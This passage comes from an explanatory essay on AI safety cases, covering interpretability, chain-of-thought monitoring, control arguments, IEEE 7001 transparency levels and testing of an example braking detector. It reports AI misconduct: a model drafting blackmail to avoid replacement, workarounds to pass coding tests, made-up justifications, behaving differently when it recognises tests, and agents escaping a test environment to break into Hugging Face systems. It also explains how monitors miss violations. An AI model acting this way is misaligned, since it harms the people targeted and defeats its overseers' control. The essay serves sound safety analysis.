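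A label found this way is a guess based on correlation, so researchers test it by intervening. While the model is running, they add to or subtract from the activation along the feature's direction and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label. Templeton and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

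Interventions can also test a chain of steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and they found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Identifying and testing this intermediate step counts as mechanistic understanding, whereas a post-hoc attribution would only have marked "Dallas" as important.

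Coverage is the main weakness. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the largest with 34 million features, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations they studied. The rest may include something important, because a feature that matters only in rare and dangerous situations adds very little to the variance. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even these explanations each covered a single answer to a short prompt, whereas an agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of words.

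### What system cards report about internals

Anthropic began to publish detailed pre-release alignment assessments in May 2025, with its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four months later, its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported interventions to address the problem of models recognising tests. Researchers suppressed internal directions associated with recognising an evaluation, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is stronger evidence than the model's own remarks about being tested, because it indicates that recognition affected the model's behaviour. It also gives developers a rough idea of how much better the model looks in a test than it should.

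Anthropic's interpretability team later studied an earlier, unreleased version of the same model and found a pattern they labelled "desperation". Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes two of the tests. In one, the model played an email assistant and drafted a blackmail plan after learning that it would soon be replaced and that an executive was having an affair. In the other, it used a workaround to pass a coding task. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made misconduct more likely. A developer could monitor this pattern during training or use, though a low reading would rule out only misconduct that arises this way.

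The researchers chose a few worrying behaviours and found internal causes for part of them, so their results do not measure what percentage of the model's behaviour has been explained. Like the best explanations of the ventilator network, the results help a safety case by supporting or undermining one particular claim. They do not show that the model contains nothing else of concern, because a search for known kinds of problem can miss an unknown kind.

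OpenAI has relied on a different source so far. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources in November 2026. Among them, Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, partly by asking whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.

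### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or take their next action. People can read it without special tools, and so can another model acting as a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, calls this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. It gives two reasons why the text might be informative. A model has to write down intermediate steps when a problem is too hard to work out entirely internally, and it may tend to write down its thinking on easier problems too.

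For a while, the results of monitoring models' reasoning were fairly good. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that models had little control over it.

A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reached its answer. In an April 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. Among the cases where the model had used the hint, the written reasoning mentioned it in 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often produced made-up justifications for those answers. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava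 have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The choice of test therefore matters as much here as it does for heatmaps.

By November 2026 both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons had become weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two quantities that stand in for how hard a model is to monitor. One is how well the model solves problems without writing anything down, which bears on whether it needs the text. The other is how well it can control what the text contains, which bears on whether the habit can be trusted. The first improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text:

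$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word $w_i$ as if choosing among eight equally likely words. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second quantity. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

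This is awkward because lower perplexity is close to what developers mean by a better model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and calls on every leading laboratory to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning grows as perplexity falls. A correlation across a few generations of models can't predict exactly how much unwritten reasoning the next generation will have, but it gives safety teams some warning.

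The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute added that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security test by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop. The institute suspects that models from one family share blind spots. A plausible account of an action may also make the monitor less likely to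 flag it, much as explanations can make people accept a machine's wrong answer. Visible reasoning has helped monitors in other tests, so developers need to measure the effect for each combination of model and monitor.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a sequence of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The framework assigns an indicator to each condition, so when several indicators raise an alarm, developers can look for the earliest condition that failed.

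The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards reasoning $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$, measured as mutual information:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model refuses half of all requests, the uncertainty about whether it will refuse is one bit, and reasoning that always reveals the answer removes all of it. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. It improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been altered this way. However, the method directly rewards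 prediction, so a text that announced "I will refuse" and gave a false reason would get a perfect score.

### Whether strong claims need internal understanding

Some safety researchers expect that safety cases for capable models will eventually have to rely on understanding how the models work. The main reason, given by Buhl and colleagues, is that once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to argue that it won't cause any, but a model that can recognise a test may behave well only when tested. Behavioural evidence then shows only how the model behaves in tests. Evidence from the model's internals or its training might show what produces the good behaviour, and so whether it will continue. Buhl and colleagues add that even developers lack this understanding.

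The claims are also so demanding that most of the argument has to come from sources other than operating experience, as it does in civil aviation. Buhl and colleagues use a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people as an example of unacceptable risk. By the $3/n$ rule, showing directly that a system's risk is below this level would take about 30 million years of operation.

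Those who would rely on safeguards reply that the argument needn't be about the model's mind. In a "control" argument, developers assume that the model may try to do harm and argue that it would fail. They can disconnect a model from the internet, for example, without understanding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a version of this approach, with several layers of protection that matter more or less at different stages. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolated environments and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. After release, it has to rely more on the model's own behaviour, because a model without access to anything is of little use to customers.

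Layers can share a cause of failure, as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs could. This is more serious with an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions, because one very capable model might defeat several layers for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI now says that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

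Visible reasoning has been one of the most important layers, and it is the closest most monitors come to understanding the model. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. A 2026 risk report by Anthropic has a section on its models' limited capacity for opaque reasoning, next to its account of monitoring and other safeguards. If that capacity grows, as Wang and colleagues expect, developers will have to replace the support that visible reasoning provides, and a better reading of the model's internals is an obvious candidate.

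Present methods can't yet support a safety case that relies on the absence of a "deception" feature. Such a case would need evidence that the search would have found the feature if it existed, and a dictionary that leaves up to a third of the variance unexplained doesn't provide it. For now, internal evidence is more convincing as a sign of a problem than as a sign that there is none.

The disagreement depends largely on how much the developer wants to claim. For a model that trains in a disconnected data centre, tests of the containment may be enough, and engineers know how to run them. For an agent with a browser, a credit card and millions of users, the developer has to rule out common causes of failure across situations that nobody has listed, and it is hard to see how behavioural tests alone could do that. Developers don't yet claim to have done this by any method. OpenAI's *Towards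 safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

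## Who has to understand the system

Different people need to understand different things about the braking detector. The engineers who trained it have to know what to fix, and the assessor has to know whether the evidence supports the safety case. The driver has to know that it switches off in heavy rain, and would gain nothing from a heatmap. After a crash, an investigator has to reconstruct what it did. Calling the detector "understandable" is therefore incomplete without saying who has to understand it and for what purpose.

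Different people often examine and approve a system. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) divides the work among an applicant, who wants to put a vehicle on the road, an assessor, who tests it independently, and an authority, which decides whether to approve it. The authority has to rely on the assessor's understanding. In the United States, one organisation often acted as both applicant and assessor.

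### Five audiences in IEEE 7001

The engineering body IEEE (2022) publishes a standard, IEEE 7001, that grades a system's transparency separately for each audience. It applies to vehicles and care robots, and also to software such as chatbots, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which several of them helped to write. They define transparency as a transfer of honest, relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the person who receives it. The draft has five audiences:

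- Users get a manual at level 1 and an interactive simulation at level 2. At level 3 they can ask a robot "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 "what would you do if…?"
- The general public and bystanders can tell that they are dealing with a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects.
- Safety certifiers see how the designers checked the system. Higher levels can require source code and, for learned systems, details of the training data.
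- Accident investigators get records of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses get evidence about the company, such as its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks.

The scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. The table gives the draft's levels for robots, in shortened form, and shows what each might mean for the braking detector:

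| Level | What investigators get | Braking detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings before and during the accident | Video of the street |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions | Camera frames, speed, pedal presses and braking |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions | Each report of a pedestrian and each decision to brake |
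| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Why the detector did or didn't report a pedestrian |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A replay of the frames alongside the decisions |

Learned systems become difficult at Level 4. The conventional software can log that it braked because a collision was less than four seconds away, the actual rule it followed. The network has no such rule to log. It could store a post-hoc explanation, but this might be wrong. The definition of transparency excludes false information, yet the assessment only checks whether the required feature is present. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) adds a question about how anyone can know that an explanation gives the real reason.

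Designers don't have to reach the top level for every audience. Winfield and colleagues imagine a hospital vacuum cleaner that needs only level 3 for investigators, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so readers learn very little from "compliant with IEEE 7001" without the five separate scores.

The scoresheet's designers chose not to sort their requirements by audience because they saw no clear distinction between the groups. That is a fair objection to a scheme that assigns each person to one group, since the engineer who trained the detector may later investigate its crash. The objection is weaker if the groups represent tasks, because the engineer then needs the records for both tasks.

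A more serious limitation is that the levels describe what information people receive, not whether they understand it, so a manual meets level 1 even if nobody can follow it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a further step in which the organisation evaluates whether the information gives users an adequate understanding. IEEE 7001 also doesn't treat company executives who approve a system's release as a separate audience.

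### What the person who approves a system has to grasp

Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that approvers should have to show that they understand the risks they accept. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that at least its writers understood the system. Bloomfield thinks time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening that evidence.

The proposal relies on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding in *True Enough* (2017). For Elgin, people understand a topic when they can use what they know about it to reason, explain and act. Their beliefs have to support each other, and evidence has to support them as a whole. A customer can learn what a cloth is like from a swatch because the swatch has the same colour and texture. Likewise, an assessor can learn about the road from test encounters only if those encounters share the features of the road that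 affect the detector. Elgin also expects any understanding to be provisional, so people should revise it when new evidence doesn't fit.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn this account into a procedure. They list four objects that a decision-maker has to understand. For a manager deciding whether to release the braking detector, these would be:

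| Object | What the manager has to understand |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the evidence supports a miss rate below one in 10,000 |
| System in context | How the camera, network, brakes, driver and streets interact |
| Decision in its frame | What the release is for, who is accountable, and what happens if it is a mistake |
| Choice of frame | Why the company is considering this detector instead of another way to protect pedestrians |

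The choice of frame matters most, because a manager who understands the other three perfectly may still be answering the wrong question.

A document called the Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It starts from a safety case in Assurance 2.0, a form of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence approach that particularly emphasizes finding defeaters. It then examines whether the argument holds together, has supporting evidence, makes acceptable simplifications, and agrees with outside sources. It must explain any disagreement with those sources.

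Elgin calls an acceptable simplification a "felicitous falsehood", a statement that people know to be inaccurate but that helps them see what matters. It has to be true enough for the decision at hand. The calculation of the car's stopping distance, for example, treats the brakes as slowing the car at a constant rate. Real brakes don't do exactly that, but the error may be small compared with the safety margin, and the simplification makes the effect of speed easy to see. Treating misses in successive frames as independent also makes calculation easier, but it is not true enough because it hides the main danger, which is a pedestrian whom the detector never finds.

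A felicitous falsehood differs from an ordinary assumption, which may turn out to be true. A reviewer should ask for evidence that an assumption holds, but for a felicitous falsehood should ask for evidence of how large its error is and under what conditions that error becomes too large.

### Testing the decision-maker

The Understanding Basis could be excellent and the manager might still not have understood it. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about the decision-maker. Its main claim is that this person understands enough to make this decision. Evidence for the claim comes from tests of five abilities. These examples come from a trial involving a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants to use an AI agent to write software for its robots:

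| Ability | Test | Standard for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Close the safety case and reconstruct how the agent's actions could lead to harm | The routes match those in the case, and the decision-maker can defend any additions |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, then answer questions for 15 minutes | The colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
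| Predict | Say which claims would weaken after changes that an expert has kept secret, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers | At least five of six answers are correct or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Look for new defeaters for 90 minutes without automated help | An expert judges at least two to be new and credible |
| Revise | Suppose a key measurement is unreliable, then say which claims weaken and how to repair the case | The answer follows the Assurance 2.0 rules for confidence |

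Nobody expects one person to master every part of a complex safety case. For each part, decision-makers state whether they can defend it themselves or are relying on someone else. If they are relying on someone else, they have to understand what the part contributes and justify their trust. This gets harder in a long chain, such as when a chief executive trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify trust in such a chain.

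Decision-makers also list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it. In the RobotCorp trial, the list included the internal architecture of Gemini 2.5, the Google DeepMind model behind the agent. The entry is labelled "felicitous ignorance", on the grounds that only the model's output matters to the decision. That is reasonable when the safety case relies on checking the agent's code and physically limiting the robots, but it would be harder to defend if the case relied on the model having no wish to cause harm.

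### The two trials

RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people. Four people worked on the trial for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They focused on scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. The safety case allowed at most a one in 10,000 chance that the agent would cause unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm meant any death, more than one casualty, or losses above $10 million over the lifetime of the products.

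The team first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that the model lacked the abilities needed to scheme. That argument covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight, and reviewers had taken its threshold for severe harm to be $1 billion. It also had defeaters the team couldn't resolve. The team narrowed the agent's use to product development, added further controls, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for controls and evidence.

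The team searched the inherited argument for felicitous falsehoods and examined four simplifications, including one that treated an AI's ability to hide its actions as equivalent to a human's. None was true enough, which made the search useful. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The team then compared the argument with guidance on human insiders and found that it omitted cases such as an agent that manipulates employees or gives an outsider access to company data.

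Writing the personal statements exposed gaps in understanding even among people who had built the case. One participant reported not understanding at all where the one-in-10,000 limit came from. The decision depended on that limit, but the case contained no derivation of it.

The second trial used the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barrett and colleagues divided it into four claims: current techniques can produce a superintelligent AI, such an AI would not share human aims, it would overpower human oversight, and the first fatal failure would be irreversible. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty against building one. No such system exists to test, so the evidence has to support theories and analogies. The team sketched an Understanding Basis but ran out of time to write a personal statement.

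Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is usable and that it improved the engineering. The RobotCorp trial supports this to some extent, since the team changed both the system and the decision. But no second team did an ordinary safety review, which might have found the same problems.

More importantly, the researchers did not try the tests on any decision-makers, so it is unknown whether the tests are practical or measure understanding well. They had not yet devised the "revise" test for the safety justification, and their design would have had decision-makers mark some of their own predictions. A further study would be needed to show whether people who pass make better decisions.

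### Prediction as a sign of understanding

Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be an especially important ability to test. Most of their tests involve predictions about the safety case, so understandability remains a separate goal from predicting the system's behavior. A manager might correctly predict that halving the overseers' capacity would undermine a particular claim without being able to predict what code the agent will write tomorrow.

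One test does require the decision-maker to predict the system's behaviour. Before seeing each result from a red team (a group that deliberately tries to make the system fail), they write down what they expect and how confident they are. Someone who remembers earlier results could do well on this test without understanding the system. It is better to test them on hypothetical changes that are not disclosed in advance, because there are no earlier results to remember.

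Correct predictions are therefore evidence of understanding, especially in new situations, but prediction and understanding remain separate goals, as aspirin and the double pendulum show. Testing all five abilities helps because it would reveal a manager who predicts well but can't explain why. A safety case that cites such a test should also state whether the person predicted the system's behaviour or how a change would affect the argument.

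The user levels in IEEE 7001 mix the two goals more thoroughly. A care robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" helps its owner predict what it will do, but the answer need not reveal how the robot works.

### Safety cases that nobody understands

A safety case can read well even if neither its author nor its reviewer understands the system. Bloomfield connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Barrett and colleagues report that one RobotCorp participant felt uneasy because a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

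AI drafting could make the problem worse. Elgin argues that people find it hard to keep a false account coherent because they have to ignore so much of what they would normally consider. An engineer who writes that the test streets are typical may remember that the test route avoided a school, and hesitation in the writing might alert a reviewer. A drafting tool that was never given this fact doesn't have to work around it, so it can produce a smooth argument without that warning sign.

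Bloomfield has worked on software that assembles safety cases automatically, and sees benefits such as fewer errors and checks for unused evidence. The software builds cases from reusable theories, which should let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories are sound. But understanding a theory well enough to check it may be as hard as reviewing the whole case. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may also miss the discussions that would have helped them understand it.

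Using another AI as the reviewer doesn't solve this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four language models on reviewing safety cases and concluded that they couldn't yet replace people. Newer models may find more errors, but an approver could accept a perfect AI review without understanding either the system or the case.

The risk is greater when the AI helps write the case for its own safety. RobotCorp's agent would write tests and descriptions of its code changes, both of which could influence reviewers. Under the team's plan, reviewers examine a change once before they see the agent's explanation of it, and the agent's material carries no weight unless someone establishes the same point independently.

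Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for arguments that are coherent for the wrong reasons by asking whether a safety case works only because its writers left out awkward facts, played down expert disagreement or narrowed the system's boundary. Bloomfield also recommends making review harder on purpose, such as by giving reviewers a plausible but flawed argument or asking them to defend a case without AI assistance.

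These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm a bad approval could do, but there is still little evidence for the problem. Bloomfield cites research on programmers whose software grew faster than their understanding of it, and acknowledges that building critical systems involves many other disciplines. Neither paper measured whether people understand AI-written safety cases less well than human-written ones.

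### Is a safety claim a claim to knowledge?

A manager who doesn't understand the braking detector might still know that it is safe, just as most people know that lifts are safe without knowing how the brakes work. Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that a safety claim backed by a safety case is a claim to fallible knowledge.

The argument begins by separating facts from values. Deciding that one miss in 10,000 is acceptable is a value judgement, but once people have set that limit, whether the detector meets it is a question of fact.

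Knowing that fact takes more than a justified belief that happens to be true. Suppose the team tested the detector on unrepresentative streets, but by luck it works equally well everywhere else. The team's belief that the detector is safe would be true and seemingly justified by the test results, but it wouldn't be knowledge. Kaas and Habli therefore require the belief to come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs.

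Even a reliable process can lead to a false belief. Safety cases use informal arguments, which allow for exceptions, and learned systems are opaque and work in varied conditions. Kaas and Habli conclude that, in practice, no one can be certain that these systems are safe.

One objection is that nobody has shown how reliable the process is. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Kaas and Habli could reply that people can know something without first proving that their method is reliable. That may satisfy a philosopher, but a regulator choosing between two safety cases needs some reason to think the method usually gives the right answer.

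Bloomfield's work suggests another objection, that knowledge may be too little to ask of an approver. If a reliable assessor tells the manager that the detector meets its requirement, the manager may know this without knowing why. If the supplier then changes the camera, the manager can't judge whether the claim still holds. Understanding would help the manager see which evidence depended on the old camera. Kaas and Habli could answer that their own example of a reliable process is reading and understanding test results, but their definition doesn't require everyone who relies on a safety claim to have gone through that process.

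They recognise that different people need different explanations. They recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which call for information that is truthful, relevant, clear and neither too long nor too short. In one example, a regulator asks whether ethnicity, gender and age could bias a ventilator system like the one that Jia and colleagues studied. The developer replies that these features have near-zero importance, so their effect is probably negligible.

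The reply is brief, clear and relevant, but it could mislead the regulator because an average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. Kaas and Habli judge a conversation partly by how efficiently it persuades the listener of a true claim. A persuaded regulator may still be unable to say what the score would hide, so asking them that would better test whether they understood the answer.

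## Whether one goal can replace another in a safety case

The braking detector's developers can define its domain fairly well, predict its miss rate in conditions like those of the tests, and explain little of how it works. Engineers disagree about whether success on the first two goals can make up for poor understanding. Some hold that nothing can replace understanding in a critical system. Others think enough testing in a defined domain can replace it, as it does for medicines. A third group would leave the network opaque and put a simple, well-understood guard around it.

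### Requiring near-complete understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply to AI the principles that engineers use for conventional computer systems that pose serious risks. Their case for understanding has four steps:

1. Critical failures must be so rare that no feasible amount of testing can show that they are rare enough.
2. Most of the confidence therefore has to exist before testing starts, and it has to come from knowing how the component works.
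3. This knowledge must be nearly complete, because a rare failure could come from any part that nobody understands.
4. Nobody has nearly complete knowledge of a trained network.

A critical safety claim therefore can't depend on a trained network alone. Bloomfield and Rushby would still let engineers use networks, but they recommend trusting them as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components, so their argument supports using a guard.

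Bloomfield and Rushby's argument depends on how rare failures have to be. Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, but 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support the braking detector's limit of one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing may be enough when people need only modest confidence, so their argument doesn't obviously apply to this detector.

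It does apply once the carmaker removes the driver. Suppose a million cars each encounter one pedestrian a week. At a rate of one miss in 10,000, the cars would miss about 5,200 pedestrians a year. Attentive drivers will brake for most of these people, but a driverless car has no such backup. A limit of one miss in 100 million would reduce the number to about one every two years. The carmaker would need 300 million encounters without a miss to demonstrate that rate by testing.

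A more serious objection is that people already rely on critical systems that nobody comes close to fully understanding. Aircraft makers use processors they have to treat partly as black boxes. Bloomfield cites a joint initiative by four US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, which found that for decades more had been spent on making software than on understanding it. As a result, organisations often can't verify that the software they depend on is safe.

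Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that failing to meet the standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Engineers can read conventional source code if they have the funding, and they can keep the most critical parts short. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 revision also asks for "thorough" instead of "near-complete" understanding, which is easier to defend because engineers may leave details unexplained if they can show that those details don't affect safety. This is possible for a program that keeps its braking code separate from its entertainment system. It is much harder for a network, where a change to almost any weight could alter the output for some frame.

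Even if engineers understood the detector completely, they would still have to work on definability and predictability. Bloomfield points out that engineers who have proved software correct still need to know whether the models used in the proof apply to the real system. For the detector, that means stating where it will operate and checking that it stays there.

### Testing in a defined domain, as with medicines

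The philosopher Alex John London defends a behavioural view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors often use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, and London argues that when causal knowledge is incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. For the braking detector, the argument would go like this:

1. What harms people is the detector's behaviour, so the safety claim should be about behaviour.
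2. A large random sample of encounters from the declared domain gives an upper bound on the miss rate there, however the detector works.
3. The detector will operate only in that domain, and will meet the same mix of encounters.
4. The detector will not change after the tests.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, challenges the use of sampling in testing. A network's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so a tester can't infer from two correct answers that the network is right about the inputs between them. Adelard concludes that testers would have to try every input to show that they had accounted for all defects.

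This is a good objection to a claim that the detector never fails, but a claim about its failure rate doesn't depend on such inferences. A pollster can estimate a party's support from a random sample without assuming that neighbours vote alike. Similarly, a random sample of encounters gives a valid bound on the failure rate, however irregular the network is.

Getting a random sample is difficult because test teams film where and when they can, and the choice of conditions can greatly affect the results. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) give results for small networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. A team with only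 afternoon images could have tested the network on thousands of them without discovering the larger error at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the error in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. The network's average performance would therefore depend on the share of landings that took place at night.

The comparison with medicines also supports the behavioural view less than it seems to. Drug regulators don't require a known mechanism, and a drug's label works much like a declared domain, stating who may take it and at what dose. But doctors can apply trial results to other patients partly because of what they know about human bodies. Even a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works knows that kidneys function much the same way in Leeds and in Lyon. The detector's developers have no comparable reason to expect a neural network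 to respond similarly to streets in the two cities.

Drug trials also leave rare harms to be discovered later. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the trial supports only the claim that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because doctors report problems after approval, and the regulators can then change the label or withdraw the drug.

A carmaker could do something similar by releasing the detector in a few cars, recording what happens and gradually adding more cars. This is probably the best defence of the behavioural view, because encounters during ordinary driving come from the conditions of use. Engineers could find many of the misses by searching for moments when the driver braked hard and the detector had reported nothing, but they would not find those where the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement in time. The first few thousand pedestrians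 would also be part of the trial without having agreed to it.

Testing can replace understanding in some uses. Suppose a hospital wants to run a frozen classifier over an archive of 100,000 X-rays. It can draw 3,000 at random, have radiologists check the classifier's answers, and put a bound on the error rate for the whole archive. The hospital can trust that bound without knowing how the classifier works, because the sample comes from the images that the classifier will process, and neither the images nor the classifier will change.

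### Putting a guard around an opaque component

The standard design for guarding an untrusted component is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. As *GURU* (2026) explains, a high-performance component that nobody has verified controls the system until the system approaches the edge of a safe range, when a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified one. Engineers have used this pattern in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. For it to make understanding of the learned part unnecessary, four things have to be true:

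1. The learned part can cause harm only through outputs that the guard can block.
2. The guard recognises every dangerous output without relying on the learned part.
3. The system has a safe alternative, and enough time to switch to it.
4. The guard and the alternative are simple enough for engineers to assure by conventional methods.

An industrial controller can meet all of these conditions. If a network adjusts the flow through a pipe and a physical stop prevents the valve from opening too far, engineers may be able to show that every setting the network can produce is safe without knowing anything about its weights. Adelard notes that the same argument would work if a random number generator controlled the valve, so the operator also needs evidence that the network does the job better than a conventional controller.

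Ghost braking is fairly easy to guard against in the braking detector, because a radar can check whether anything is there when the network reports a pedestrian. Guarding against a missed pedestrian is much harder, because the guard has to detect someone the network has not reported. More generally, Adelard explains that if a conventional system could always work out the right answer, developers would use it instead of AI.

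Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for self-driving cars and many other systems also need AI to perceive their surroundings, so engineers still have to seek direct evidence about the AI. They suggest reducing the trust placed in any one perception component by using diverse components, several layers of defence and very small operating domains.

A guard can also have an easier task than the component it protects. It doesn't have to recognise pedestrians if it can detect any solid object in the car's path. In the Uber crash, a guard that ignored labels and braked for any object on a collision course might have saved the woman. But it would also have braked more often for harmless objects, the kind of false alarm that had led Uber to delay braking.

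The guard and the network can also share a cause of failure, as Butler and Finelli's separately written programs could. For example, a parked van that hides someone from the camera may also block the radar. Copies of the same component are even more prone to shared failures. *GURU* notes that the main concern about such failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

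The need for a safe alternative is another problem. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a trusted system that takes over when the AI managing a communication network fails, and hands control back when the AI recovers. Even with such a system, it can be difficult to make the switch fast and smooth. Adelard thinks a conventional replacement is unlikely to be available for most AI components, so the system will probably have to hand over to a person. The car has little time to do this when a collision is less than four seconds away.

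A guard therefore reduces how much of the system people have to understand, but engineers still have to know which outputs are dangerous, whether the guard catches them, and what could defeat both parts at once. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 study of AI agents, similarly concludes that runtime safeguards are necessary but don't replace evidence that connects them to requirements, simulations and audits.

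### Adding up the misses

Some made-up numbers for the braking detector show how much each kind of evidence can contribute. They depend on several assumptions:

- The team tested 30,000 encounters inside the declared domain without a miss. This gives a 95% upper bound of one miss in 10,000, and the calculation treats the bound as if it were the actual rate.
- 0.5% of encounters on the road fall outside the domain, for instance in fog that the rain sensor doesn't register.
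- The monitor catches 95% of those encounters and leaves them to the driver. They don't count as misses, however well or badly the driver copes.
- The detector misses every pedestrian in the 5% that the monitor doesn't catch.
- The monitor never switches the detector off inside the domain.
- A miss counts even if the driver brakes in time.

Treating the bound as a rate is convenient but not strictly correct, because the true rate could be higher than the bound or much lower.

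Let $w$ be the share of encounters outside the domain, $c$ the share of these that the monitor catches, $m$ the miss rate in the rest, and $r$ the miss rate inside the domain. Then

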